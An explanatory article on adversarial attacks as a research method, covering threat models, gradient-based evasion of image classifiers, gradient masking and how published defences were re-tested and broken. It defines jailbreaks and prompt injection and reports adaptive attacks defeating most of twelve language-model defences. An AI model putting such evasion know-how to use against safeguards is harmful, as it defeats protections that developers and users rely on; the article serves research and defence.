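# Adversarial attacks as a research method in machine learning

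## What is an adversarial attack, and what does an attack paper report?

An adversarial attack is a deliberate search for inputs or opponent strategies that make a machine-learning system fail. Researchers have run such attacks on spam filters, malware detectors, image classifiers, game-playing programs and chatbots, and publish the results as research in their own right. The best-known kind starts with an input the system handles correctly and changes it slightly until the system gets it wrong.

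Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, gave the example that made the subject famous. They randomly picked photographs that AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled correctly, and computed a faint pattern to add to each one. The altered photographs looked the same as the originals to a human eye. In every example printed in the paper, AlexNet labelled the altered photograph "ostrich, Struthio camelus". The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065, on a scale where pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1.

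An adversarial example, a term first used for altered photographs, is an input that someone has changed, often imperceptibly, so that a model gets it wrong. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still uses nearly the same definition. An adversarial attack is the search for such an input.

### The vocabulary of attacks

A claim to have broken a system means little until the researcher states the threat model, which describes what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Many papers distinguish targeted attacks, where the attacker wants one particular wrong answer, from untargeted attacks, where the attacker wants any wrong answer.

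The usual division by attacker knowledge is between white-box attacks, where the attacker sees the model's internals, and black-box attacks, where the attacker sees only its outputs. In *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, Biggio and Roli (2017) add a grey-box setting for attackers who know, for example, the type of model but not its trained parameters. They also warn against taking "black-box" too literally, because a black-box attacker can still know a good deal about the model. Someone attacking an animal classifier, for instance, knows that its inputs are pixels and that its developer trained it on pictures of animals.

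Capability covers what the attacker is allowed to access or change. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a set of lecture slides by Carlini, distinguishes evasion, which modifies the inputs to a finished model, from poisoning, which modifies the data the model learns from. It also lists two kinds of attack that aim to obtain secrets rather than cause errors: extracting training data from a model, and stealing the model itself by studying its outputs. Adversarial examples are a form of evasion. Evasion attacks also have constraints. For example, malware modified to get past a detector must still run to be useful.

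A defence is a change to a model or its surroundings meant to make attacks fail. Adversarial training, the most familiar defence, trains a model on attacks made against it. A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within stated limits changes the output on given inputs. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the particular defence it faces.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. A prompt injection is a set of instructions hidden in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, that diverts it from its user's task. The person typing is normally the attacker in a jailbreak but often the victim in a prompt injection. In games, there may be no altered input, because the attacker is an opponent making legal moves. The measure used in games is exploitability, which is how much a best-responding opponent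 can gain against a fixed strategy.

### From spam filters to image classifiers

Much of this began with spam. In early 2004 John Graham-Cumming, who wrote the spam filter POPFile, described an experiment at a conference at MIT. According to Slashdot's *Armoring Spam Against Anti-Spam Filters* (2004), which quotes a BBC report, he sent himself the same message 10,000 times, adding a fixed number of random words to each copy. He used the copies that got through to train a second, "evil" filter, which helped him find the words that got spam past the first one. Today this would be called a black-box attack, because he needed to know only which copies got through.

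Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues formalized the problem the same year in *Adversarial Classification*. They pointed out that nearly all data-mining algorithms assume the process generating the data is independent of what the data miner does. Spammers break that assumption by rewriting their messages in response to the filter. Domingos (2004), presenting *Adversarial Classification* at a seminar that November, said the only remedy at the time was to rebuild the classifier repeatedly by hand. A year later, in *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek objected that the earlier work had assumed the attacker had perfect knowledge of the classifier, which they thought unrealistic. They studied an attacker who must reverse-engineer the filter, and they assigned a penalty to every change to a message.

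Those early targets were linear classifiers. A linear spam filter gives each word a weight, adds up the weights of the words in a message, and marks the message as spam if the total passes a threshold. Biggio and Roli recount that attackers could change the most heavily weighted words first, and that before 2010 researchers responded by spreading the weights more evenly so that a spammer had to change more words. Meanwhile, the idea spread that nonlinear classifiers might be safer. In 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov presented a nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files. Their most aggressive evasion strategy succeeded for only 0.025% of the malicious examples, and they suspected that the nonlinearity was protecting the detector.

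The earlier strategy suited linear classifiers, so a nonlinear classifier that resisted it could still be vulnerable to an attack designed for nonlinear classifiers. Biggio, Corona and colleagues, including Šrndić and Laskov, developed such an attack in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (presented in 2013, posted online in 2017). They used the gradient of the classifier's score, a list of slopes, one per input feature, that gives the direction in which a small change raises the score fastest. By changing inputs in the opposite direction to lower the score, they evaded nonlinear classifiers, including neural networks.

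Szegedy's group started from a different question, what deep networks had learned, and independently reached a similar method. They searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network label it differently. Biggio and Roli write that the group expected visible alterations to the objects or the background but got changes that people could hardly see.

Szegedy and colleagues found that adversarial perturbations caused more errors than much larger random noise. When they added so much random noise to handwritten digits that people could barely read them, the classifier still got 51% right, but it got none right on adversarial examples with roughly a sixteenth of that distortion. Examples computed for one small network also made a second, separately trained network err 20.3% of the time, while random noise of greater magnitude caused it no errors. This property, called transfer,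 is a large part of why black-box attacks are practical, since an attacker can compute examples on a substitute model and use them against the target.

Biggio and Roli complain that later papers date the field from the deep-learning results and keep rediscovering what security researchers already knew. The complaint seems fair with regard to method. But nobody had shown before 2013 that the best image classifiers would fail on pictures that looked untouched, and that result drew many researchers to the field.

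### The attack as an optimisation problem

Attacks of this kind use the loss, which *On the (In-)Security of Machine Learning* (Carlini, 2018) defines as a measure of how wrong the network is on an input for a given label. For a photograph of a dog, a good network has a small loss on the label "dog" and a large loss on the label "guacamole". Training adjusts the network's parameters to make the loss on correct labels small, while an attacker keeps the parameters fixed and changes the image to make it large.

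Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, state the problem in a form that much later work shares:

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over all changes δ with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i

Here x is the original image, y its correct label, θ the network's parameters and L the loss. The change δ has one entry per pixel, and ε (epsilon) limits how much any single pixel may change. This limit is a poor proxy for whether a person would notice the change, as Mądry and colleagues acknowledge when they call for better notions of similarity. Its size matters a great deal. They cite a defence whose designers reported 70% accuracy at an epsilon of 0.7, with brightness running from 0 to 1. An attacker who can change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into a uniform grey square, which no classifier can label, so the defence can only have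 reached 70% because it was tested against a weak attack.

The simplest way to attack the problem takes one step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, named it the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The attacker computes the slope of the loss with respect to each pixel and keeps only its sign. The attacker then raises each pixel with a positive slope by epsilon and lowers each pixel with a negative slope by the same amount. If the loss were a linear function of the pixels, no other change of at most epsilon per pixel would raise it more. This takes one backward pass through the network, the same operation that training repeats constantly. With an epsilon of 0.25 on handwritten digits (a visible change, but the digits are still easy to read), Goodfellow and colleagues got one network to misclassify 89.4% of the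 altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

A real network's loss is nonlinear, so the gradient at the original image may be a poor guide for one large step. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, therefore took many small steps, each changing every pixel by 1 brightness level out of 255. After each step, the attacker clips any pixel that is more than epsilon from its original value back to that limit, then computes the gradient at the new image and repeats. Their rule gives 10 iterations for an epsilon of 8 and 20 for an epsilon of 16. Mądry and colleagues called the same idea projected gradient descent, and started from a random point within epsilon of the original image, sometimes restarting from several such points.

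How much the choice of attack matters shows up in the results of Mądry and colleagues for one adversarially trained network on CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs, with an epsilon of 8 levels:

| Attack on the same network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| Seven steps, computed on a normally trained copy | 86.0% |
| Seven steps, computed on a separately trained copy | 64.2% |
| One step, white-box | 56.1% |
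| Seven steps, white-box | 50.0% |
| Twenty steps, white-box | 45.8% |

Anyone who tried only the transferred attack in the second row would have thought the network nearly invulnerable. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model gets right under every attack the threat model allows. Nobody can run every attack, so the 45.8% is only an upper bound on this network's robust accuracy, and a better attack could lower that bound.

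Language models fit the scheme badly. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, point out that text is discrete, so an attacker cannot change a word by a small epsilon, and that "harmful output" has no formal definition to use in place of the loss. A cap on the change also makes little sense. Image attacks need one because turning a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog does not fool a classifier, but a developer wants a chatbot to withhold dangerous material whatever anyone types.

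### Why tiny changes add up

Oddly, a change too small to see can overturn a model's confident answer. Goodfellow and colleagues explained this with a linear model, and the arithmetic is short enough to do in full.

Suppose a classifier multiplies each of 10,000 pixels by a weight, adds up the products, and outputs "dog" when the total is positive. Every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and epsilon is 0.03, which is about 8 brightness levels out of 255. The attacker raises each pixel whose weight is negative by 0.03 and lowers each pixel whose weight is positive by the same amount. Each change lowers the total by only 0.01 × 0.03 = 0.0003, but the 10,000 changes together lower it by 3.

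If a coin toss instead decides whether each pixel moves up or down by 0.03, each pixel still changes the score by as much as before, but about half the changes raise it and half lower it, so they mostly cancel. The typical size of a sum of such independent random effects grows with the square root of their number, so the score shifts by about √10,000 × 0.0003 = 0.03, a hundredth of the shift the attacker achieved.

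If the classifier converts its score to a probability with the standard logistic function, a score of 2 means 88% confidence in "dog". A typical random change shifts that confidence by at most about a third of a percentage point. The attack lowers the score to −1 and the confidence to 27%.

In general, with n pixels and weights of average size m, the aligned change shifts the score by ε × m × n, while a random change shifts it by roughly ε × m × √n when the weights are of equal size. The aligned change therefore shifts the score about √n times as far, and this ratio grows with the size of the image. Testing a model on noisy pictures gives little warning of an attack because random noise almost never lines up with the weights.

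The linear explanation is exact for linear models. Goodfellow and colleagues took a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate and raised its error to 99% using the gradient-sign method with an epsilon of 0.25. For deep networks, however, *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) presents measurements that contradict the linear explanation.

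### What goes into an attack paper

An attack paper is a paper whose main contribution is showing that a system or defence fails. It normally names a target, states a threat model, describes a method, reports the attack's success rate and the resources it needs, compares it with earlier attacks, and discusses what the results imply for defences. The 2013 paper by Biggio and colleagues already includes all of these elements.

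The main targets were detectors that classified PDF files by counting how often each of about 100 structural keywords appeared. The attacker wanted a malicious file to pass as harmless. In the first scenario, she knew everything about the detector. In the second, she knew only the features and the type of classifier, so she trained a substitute on 100 files labelled by querying the real detector. She could add keywords but not remove them, because removal tends to corrupt a PDF. Earlier evasion methods worked only on linear classifiers and a limited class of others, whereas the gradient method worked on any classifier with a smooth enough score.

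The paper measured success as the share of malicious files that a detector missed when set to flag 0.5% of harmless files by mistake. It measured the size of the change to a file by the number of added keywords. The linear detector missed almost every malicious file after 5 to 10 additions, and an attacker working from the substitute did only slightly worse.

The neural networks at first seemed much harder to evade, but the paper traced this to flat regions in the networks' score, where the gradient is close to zero and the search stalls. Adding a term that drew the malicious file towards the features of legitimate ones got the search moving again, and evasion rose. A defence can produce the same flatness. Researchers call this gradient masking, because the defence hides the gradient that attacks follow without removing the weakness.

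Biggio and colleagues suggested drawing a tighter boundary around legitimate files or adding attack samples to the training data, and expected either change to cause more false alarms. Goodfellow and colleagues tried the second remedy, known as adversarial training, on handwritten digits. It cut their network's error on one-step adversarial examples from 89.4% to 17.9%, though the network's remaining mistakes were still made with high confidence.

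An attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of targets, on which an attack achieves its stated goal. These two rates can differ greatly. An attacker who tries 20 times on each of 10 images, and succeeds once on each, has a success rate of 100% by target and 5% by attempt. Papers also measure what an attack requires in different ways, such as computing time, the number of queries to the system, the amount of visible change, or hours of human effort.

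A careful paper also states the limits of its evidence. Kurakin and colleagues compared one-step and iterated attacks on the same classifier, using all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. They then printed some of the altered images and photographed the prints with a phone, and many of the photographs still fooled the classifier. They noted that their main experiments gave the attacker full knowledge of the model, and that they took the photographs in ordinary indoor light with the camera pointed almost straight at the page.

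When the target is a product that people use, the researchers must also decide whom to tell. Under coordinated disclosure, they inform the affected developer first and publish after an agreed delay. Researchers can err by overselling the result, claiming a wider or more serious weakness than the attack demonstrated, or by under-communicating it, leaving those affected unaware of the weakness or its extent.

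## Why does breaking a system count as a research contribution?

A claim that a classifier withstands small changes to a photograph covers every change the threat model permits. One change that fools the classifier refutes the claim, but a failed attack doesn't prove it, since a better attack might succeed. Designers also tend to search badly for flaws in their own work, so much of the searching falls to outsiders, whose usual incentive is academic credit. Cryptographers had worked out most of this argument long before anyone attacked a neural network.

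### One success against many failures

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, call robustness a "negative goal", because a defence is effective only if no attack can get past it. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, describes the same asymmetry throughout computer security. A successful break-in shows that a system is insecure, but no observation can show that it is secure, since even years without an incident may only mean that nobody has found the flaw yet.

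Ordinary accuracy is much easier to measure than worst-case performance, since a researcher can run a classifier on a few thousand typical images and take the average. Random sampling is nearly useless for finding the worst case. Carlini and colleagues point out that if a system fails once in a billion tries, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of hitting a failure. An attacker looks for the failure directly. Carlini and colleagues therefore see a use for attacks even where a real attacker is unlikely, for instance to estimate how badly a self-driving car's vision could fail in unforeseen conditions.

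Without a threat model, a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute, because the designer can dismiss any successful attack as out of bounds, or trivially easy to refute, because an attacker who can rewrite the network's parameters always wins. A stated threat model also limits which attacks count as breaking the defence. Suppose a designer claims that a defence is robust to changes of at most 1.5 in L2 distance, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. An attacker who changes every pixel of a 784-pixel image by 0.1 has made a change of 2.8. Carlini and colleagues consider such results important and useful, but they would not call them a break, because the designer never claimed robustness to changes that large.

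In machine learning, refutation is usually a matter of degree. A paper that reports 60% robust accuracy on 1,000 test images in effect makes 600 claims, one for each image it counts as safe. An attack that breaks one of those images lowers the accuracy only to 59.9%, which is too small a drop to refute the paper, so an attack paper needs to show a large drop.

A failed attack is weak evidence that a defence is secure, partly because attacks often fail for mundane reasons, such as a correctable mistake in how the researcher applied them. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes altering the defence so that it definitely has adversarial examples, then running the original attack on the altered version. If the attack finds none, its failure against the real defence is little evidence of security. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues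 (2025) still complained of tests with mismatched models, unverified attack code and unequal computing budgets. Their benchmark, AttackBench, ranks implementations of attacks under the same conditions. Even a well-run attack that fails is evidence only about the attacks known at the time, which is why *Security Science (SecSci), Basic Concepts and Mathematical Foundations* (2025) holds that every security claim has a lifetime.

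Herley argues that an attack can refute the claim that a defence is enough, but no observation can refute the claim that a defence is necessary. He had used a six-character, lower-case password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but this doesn't refute the advice that such passwords are unsafe, because someone could still break into the account. Researchers who learn mainly from attacks will therefore find many reasons to add defences and hardly any to drop one.

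### Why outsiders do the searching

After months of work on a defence, its designer may see the standard attacks fail and conclude that the defence works. Carlini and colleagues quote the physicist Richard Feynman's warning that "you are the easiest person to fool", and ask designers at this point to try as hard as they can to break what they have built. Running the standard attacks is a poor substitute because they were tuned against earlier defences, and a new defence may hamper them without removing any weakness, as gradient masking does. Designers also have a conflict of interest, since a successful attack would ruin their own paper.

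Attacks by outsiders can show that a defence is much weaker than its designers reported. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to 12 language-model defences and reached success rates above 90% against most of them. The designers had mostly reported rates near zero.

The cryptographer Bruce Schneier wrote in his newsletter, *Crypto-Gram*, that anyone from a clueless amateur to the best in the field "can create an algorithm that he himself can't break" (Schneier, 1998), a point security researchers still repeat. The hard part is making one that nobody else can break after years of analysis, and he thought the only way to prove that was to have the best cryptographers spend years trying to break it.

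Schneier also said that most cryptography conferences rejected new ciphers from unknown designers unless they came with extensive analysis, but accepted papers that broke existing ciphers, so newcomers built their reputations by breaking ciphers. He thought this produced better designers. His team spent over 1,000 hours analysing its cipher Twofish, much of it on breaking simplified versions, and he credited the cipher's strength more to the analysis than to the design.

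### From military ciphers to public contests

The habit of assuming a well-informed attacker goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist who taught German in Paris. In January 1883, he complained in *La cryptographie militaire* that French scholars were recommending ciphers for war that a moderately experienced codebreaker could solve in under an hour. He also described an enciphered dispatch that reached the war ministry one Sunday during the Russo-Turkish war, while the head of the cipher office was away. The minister did not know the key, so he asked a staff officer, who was his son, to try without it, and the officer deciphered it within a few hours.

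The second of Kerckhoffs' six requirements for a military cipher was that the system must not require secrecy and could fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. By "system" he meant the tables, codebooks and machines, not the key. Too many people in an army handle such equipment for it to stay secret. Petitcolas's *Kerckhoffs' Principle* states the modern version, which is that security must lie in the choice of keys alone and that everyone should treat the rest as public knowledge.

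Kerckhoffs also felt he had to defend publishing weaknesses at all. He argued that exposing a situation France's enemies could easily exploit did not make him a bad citizen, and he blamed the misplaced confidence in bad ciphers partly on the lack of serious published work on codebreaking.

Machine-learning researchers adopted Kerckhoffs's principle by assuming that an attacker knows how the defence works. Carlini and colleagues let a defender keep some information secret if it is easy to replace and an attacker cannot work it out by querying the system. For example, a defender can keep secret the random numbers drawn afresh for each input, but not a single random vector added to every output, because an attacker can find that vector by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

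*Gaming security by obscurity* (2011) objects that the principle lets attackers probe the system freely while the system may not probe them, which makes security look like a game biased in the attackers' favour. The objection has some force for deployed products, because a company can ban an account that seems to be trying one attack after another. But an attacker with a copy of the model can experiment offline and send only the attack that worked. A white-box break is thus better evidence about a defence than about the danger to a particular service.

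The search for a new American encryption standard in the late 1990s shows public attack working as a method of selection. In August 1998 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) accepted 15 candidate ciphers and asked cryptographers everywhere to analyse them. According to Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues (1999), in *Status Report on the First Round of the Development*, the first round brought in 28 papers and 56 sets of comments. Analysts reported major attacks on five candidates, and NIST dropped all five. (They were also among the slowest, so the attacks were not the only reason.)

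Some of these attacks were far from practical. The attack on the LOKI97 cipher needed about 2⁵⁶ blocks of text in both original and encrypted form. At 16 bytes a block, that is more than a billion gigabytes. NIST still counted it as a major attack, because a cipher with a key of at least 128 bits should take far longer to break.

Analysts also learned from attacks that did not break the full cipher. These ciphers repeat a scrambling step, called a round, and attackers usually start with versions that have fewer rounds. If a cipher needs 10 rounds to resist known attacks and its designers specified 12, its security margin is 20%. Nechvatal and colleagues warned that such figures are only estimates. They also noted that nobody had submitted a security analysis of some candidates, so the absence of a reported attack could mean that nobody had looked for one.

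### Upper and lower bounds

Researchers can rarely compute robust accuracy exactly, but they can trap it between two numbers. Take a classifier that someone tests on 1,000 images, with two attacks and a method of proof:

| Test | Images still right | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 900 | 90% |
| Attack A | 600 | 60% |
| Attack B | 500 | 50% |
| Both attacks, image by image | 450 | 45% |
| Proof that no permitted attack works | 300 | 30% |

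The classifier fails on at least 550 images, either without an attack or under one of the attacks, so robust accuracy cannot exceed 45%. The 300 images with a proof are safe from every permitted attack, including attacks that nobody has invented, so robust accuracy cannot be below 30%. The other 150 images have neither a successful attack nor a proof, so nobody knows whether they are robust. A better attack would lower the upper bound, and a better proof would raise the lower one. Testing with only attack A would have given a robust accuracy of 60%, which is at least 15 percentage points too high.

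The fourth row matters because researchers commonly report the worst single attack, here B at 50%. But B misses 50 images that A breaks, and a real attacker can try both on each image. *New CleverHans Feature* (Goodfellow, 2018), which describes an addition to a software library of attacks, recommends combining the attacks image by image. In its extreme case, each of n attacks breaks a different one of n images. Each attack alone has an error rate of 1/n, which is close to zero when n is large, but an attacker who can choose among them breaks every image.

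The linear classifier described earlier gives the simplest example of a proof. No permitted change can move its score by more than 3. If it gives a photograph of a dog a score of 5, the score stays above zero after any permitted change, so the photograph is certified. A score of 2 is too low for a certificate, and in this case an attack does succeed.

Deep networks are harder to certify. One method computes, layer by layer, the lowest and highest value each unit could take under any permitted change. It assumes that all the units could reach their extremes at once, which may be impossible for any actual image. The ranges therefore grow too wide and some robust images fail to get a certificate, so the lower bound can be well below the true value.

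Carlini and colleagues prefer proofs of robustness where they are available. In 2019, however, they found that most proof methods worked only on networks designed for them, and that the best unproven defences often had estimated robustness orders of magnitude greater than that of proven defences. They also pointed out that the proofs cover only specific images. Unlike a proof about a cipher, which isn't limited to a list of test messages, a proof for 300 test photographs guarantees nothing about any other photograph.

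Every proof also depends on its assumptions. *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening* (2024) explains that security proofs concern a model of a system, so an attacker can break the real system even if everything proved about the model is true. For example, a certificate against small changes to each pixel gives no protection against rotating the picture.

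### How far the comparison with ciphers goes

A cipher has an exact goal, which is to be secure against every possible attacker within stated computing limits. A cipher that revealed one message in ten would be useless, whereas the classifier in the table mislabels one image in ten even when nobody is attacking it. Nobody can write down the correct label for every possible image either, so researchers use the rule that a small change to an image should not alter its label.

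Machine learning and cryptography have very different standards of success. Adversarially trained image classifiers usually get 50% to 70% of images right under the attacks they trained on, Nicholas Carlini said in *The Adversarial Mind*, an episode of the Cognitive Revolution podcast. He said an attacker facing 70% accuracy would try four times. If the tries are independent, at least one works with probability 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. By contrast, NIST considered a cipher too weak even though breaking it required 2⁵⁶ blocks of text.

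Nasr and colleagues accept that a defence can rely on the amount of computation needed to attack it, as ciphers do, but they give no credit for computation that a cluster of graphics processors could finish in 24 hours. This is the right standard for judging whether a defence removes a weakness, but it can be too strict for judging whether the defence is useful. A filter that makes spam ten times as expensive to send may be well worth having, even if a cryptographer would call it broken.

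Ciphers are also easier to replace than machine learning models. When analysts broke LOKI97, NIST had 14 other candidates, and one of the finalists, Rijndael, became the standard. Someone who learns that an image classifier is vulnerable may have no robust classifier to switch to. But replacing a broken cipher does nothing for data already encrypted with it, which anyone who kept a copy could now read, as Carlini (2024) points out in *Why I attack*. Attacks refute claims in machine learning much as they do in cryptography, but discarding the broken system and using another is often not an option.

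### Why the choice of target matters

Schneier wrote that cryptographers prefer to attack ciphers that come from respected designers, appear in widely used products or are described in the academic literature. They do so partly because these are the results they can publish, but people also learn more from breaking a strong system.

Breaking a system is more informative when researchers expected it to hold. Information theory measures the surprise in an event of probability p as log₂(1/p) bits. If researchers give an untested defence a 95% chance of failing, its failure carries 0.07 bits. If they give a system that has withstood years of attack only a 10% chance of failing, its failure carries 3.3 bits, about 45 times as much. These probabilities are invented, but Carlini and colleagues found that most proposed defences quickly turn out to have incorrect or incomplete evaluations, so another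 failure should not be surprising.

A weak target's failure is also harder to explain. If a small, hastily trained classifier fails, the cause could be a bug, a shortage of data or something common to all neural networks. The first two are less likely if the system had plenty of data and a long record of resisting attacks. But when researchers prefer strong targets, obscure systems go untested, even if many people depend on them.

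### Is a flaw in an imperfect system a discovery?

Learned models are known to make mistakes, so a paper that shows one more may seem to add nothing new. Carlini, who says he has coauthored more attacks on adversarial-example defences than everybody else combined, partly agrees. In the podcast interview, he recalled breaking a defence from a leading security conference in an hour or two. In such cases, he said, "I'm not developing new science". He goes through the failures he has seen before until he finds the one that fits.

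His earlier work on websites suggests when a flaw counts as a research contribution. In the early 2010s he found at least a hundred flaws in web applications and reported them to the developers, but mostly didn't publish them because other people had nothing to learn from any particular one. He did publish a study of Chrome extensions, in which over half of those examined were vulnerable. Those flaws were of a kind that other developers would keep reproducing unless someone described it.

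Breaking a system is useful even when researchers already expect it to have flaws, because the attack can show which flaw it has, how easily an attacker can exploit it and whether other systems share it. Engineers know that every bridge has a breaking load, but they still want to know what it is. As Carlini puts it, nobody can fix something without knowing that it is broken. Even an attack that takes an hour and uses no new idea can correct a published figure that other researchers were about to rely on.

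The objection does hold for a paper that applies a known method to a system nobody had claimed was robust and doesn't explain why the system failed. Such a paper refutes no claim, and most readers could have guessed the result.

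## What have attacks shown about published defences?

Most published defences against adversarial examples failed against attackers who knew how they worked. Since 2016 a small group of researchers, always including Carlini, has re-tested defences in batches and compared the results with those the designers reported. Adversarial training is the main defence that held up, but it only partly protects image classifiers.

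### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation looked very promising in 2016 because it cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. The designer trains one network, then uses its outputs as the labels for a second. An image originally labelled "7" might now be labelled 80% "7" and 20% "1". While training both networks, the designer divides the raw class scores, called logits, by a constant called the temperature before converting them to probabilities. The finished network skips this division. The softer labels were supposed to stop the second network from fitting its training images too closely, which might remove the blind spots where adversarial examples lay.

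In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the defence stopped both the fast gradient sign method and the attack on which its designers had first tested it. The same month, Carlini and Wagner showed in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* that the protection came from the size of the logits. A network trained with its logits divided by 100 learns to make them about 100 times larger. On handwritten digits, the average total size of the logits was 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one.

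For example, if a network has two classes and the logit for "7" is 5 higher than the logit for "1", it gives "7" a probability of 99.3%, and a small change to the image still moves that probability a little. If the lead is 500, the probability differs from 1 by about 10⁻²¹⁷. The computer rounds this difference to zero, so the slope the attacker wants to follow is also zero. The original attack avoided the rounding by using the logits directly, but it gave equal weight to large changes in logits that had no effect on the outcome.

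Carlini and Wagner divided the finished network's logits by 100 before computing the gradient. This brings a lead of 500 back to 5 and doesn't change which logit is largest, so an image that fools the rescaled network also fools the real one. With this and two other small changes, the attack's success rate rose from 0.45% to 96.4%, and it altered 4.7% of the pixels on average. The same attack succeeded on only 86% of images against an ordinary network. (They had tuned it against distilled networks, so the comparison is not entirely fair, as they say themselves.)

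A month later, Carlini and Wagner (2016) presented three stronger attacks in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. One minimises the number of pixels changed, one the L2 distance, and one the largest change to any pixel. All three found adversarial examples for every image they tried, on both distilled and ordinary networks. The distilled network also misclassified examples that an ordinary network misclassified with high confidence, so an attacker did not need access to the distilled network's internals.

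### Detecting adversarial examples

By 2017 several groups had turned from labelling adversarial examples correctly to detecting and rejecting them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested all ten methods from the first seven papers to propose such detectors. Against an attacker who didn't know about the detector, six of the ten did much worse than their designers had believed. One detector, which examined the network's inner layers, caught 99% of adversarial examples made with older, weaker attacks. Against Carlini and Wagner's attack, the best version they could train caught 81% and also flagged 28% of ordinary images.

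They then attacked each detector with full knowledge of it. Five of the ten did not increase robustness, three increased it slightly, and two helped only on simple datasets. The attacks usually treated "adversarial" as an extra label, so that a ten-label classifier and its detector became one eleven-label classifier. The attacker then looked for a nearby image that received a wrong label among the original ten. One defence had trained its network with this eleventh label, and it caught 98.5% of adversarial digits when the attacker ignored the defence. When the attacker targeted the retrained network, every attempt succeeded, with changes to the images only 10% larger on average. An attacker who lacked the network's parameters and trained a copy on different data still succeeded 98% of the time.

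The same method at first failed on a detector that ran each image through the network 30 times, switching off random units on each run, and flagged images whose outputs varied. The detector caught 60% of the adversarial examples. Carlini and Wagner traced the failure to their loss function, which varied so much in scale that gradient descent worked badly, and they replaced it. A designer who had stopped after the first attempt could have published a detector that only seemed to work.

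Several designers mistook a quirk of the data or of particular attacks for a general property of adversarial examples. One group found a clear statistical difference between natural and adversarial digits. The difference came from the border of the standard digit images, which is almost always blank but picked up faint marks during attacks. The difference disappeared on small colour photographs, which have no blank border. Another detector flagged images whose representations in the network differed from those of the training data, but 80% of adversarial photographs scored as more typical than the originals.

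That second detector did make attacks on digits harder, raising the average change an attacker needed from 2.05 to 3.81, which is about where people begin to notice it. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) examined whether partial gains add up, and found that combinations of weak defences were not much harder to break than their individual components.

### How gradient masking works

Distillation is an example of gradient masking, which hides the slope but leaves the weakness in place. Rounding the input is a simpler example. In the earlier example of a linear classifier, an attacker lowered the score for a photograph of a dog from 2 to −1 by changing each of the photograph's 10,000 pixels by 0.03. Suppose a designer tries to erase such small changes by rounding every pixel to the nearest tenth before the classifier receives it.

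The gradient vanishes at once. A pixel with a brightness of 0.63 becomes 0.6, and so does a pixel at 0.631. A tiny change to the pixel therefore has no effect on the score, and the slope is zero. (At 0.65 exactly, the rounded value jumps and there is no slope at all.)

The fast gradient sign method moves each pixel by 0.03 times the sign of its slope. When every slope is zero, the attack returns the original photograph, and taking a hundred small steps instead of one doesn't help. Someone who ran only this test would report that the defence had lost no accuracy under attack.

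But rounding has not removed the weakness. If the pixels' brightness values are spread evenly, a shift of 0.03 moves about 30% of the pixels across a rounding threshold, and each of those changes by a full 0.1. The average change is 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03, the same as without rounding, so the score still falls by about 3. The attacker has lost only the information about which way to move each pixel.

A smooth substitute restores that information. The attacker passes the image through the real rounding step and the classifier as usual. When working backwards to compute the slopes, however, the attacker pretends that the rounding step returned its input unchanged, which gives it a slope of 1 instead of 0. This is a reasonable approximation because a rounded pixel is never more than 0.05 from its original value. In symbols, if g is the rounding step and f the classifier's score, the attacker uses

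∇f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f(z), evaluated at z = g(x)

The slopes now equal the classifier's weights, and the attack finds the right direction for every pixel.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) named this technique Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. In a deep network, the slopes borrowed from the substitute are slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps. They also found that the attacker must keep the defence's real operation, such as rounding, on the forward pass. When they used the substitute on both passes, the attack became many times less effective or failed completely.

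### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye and colleagues used the technique on defences from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine-learning conferences. They took every accepted paper that claimed white-box robustness without a proof, nine in all, so nobody can say they picked easy targets. Seven of the nine relied on hidden gradients. Under each paper's own threat model, they broke six of these completely and one partly. Some of the results, as accuracy under attack:

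| Defence | Designers' figure | After re-testing |
|---|---|---|
| Input transformations, including rounding (ImageNet) | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding (ImageNet) | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which "purifies" images with a generative model (CIFAR-10) | 46% | 9% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training (CIFAR-10) | 80% | 30% |
| Adversarial training alone (CIFAR-10) | 45.8% | 47% |

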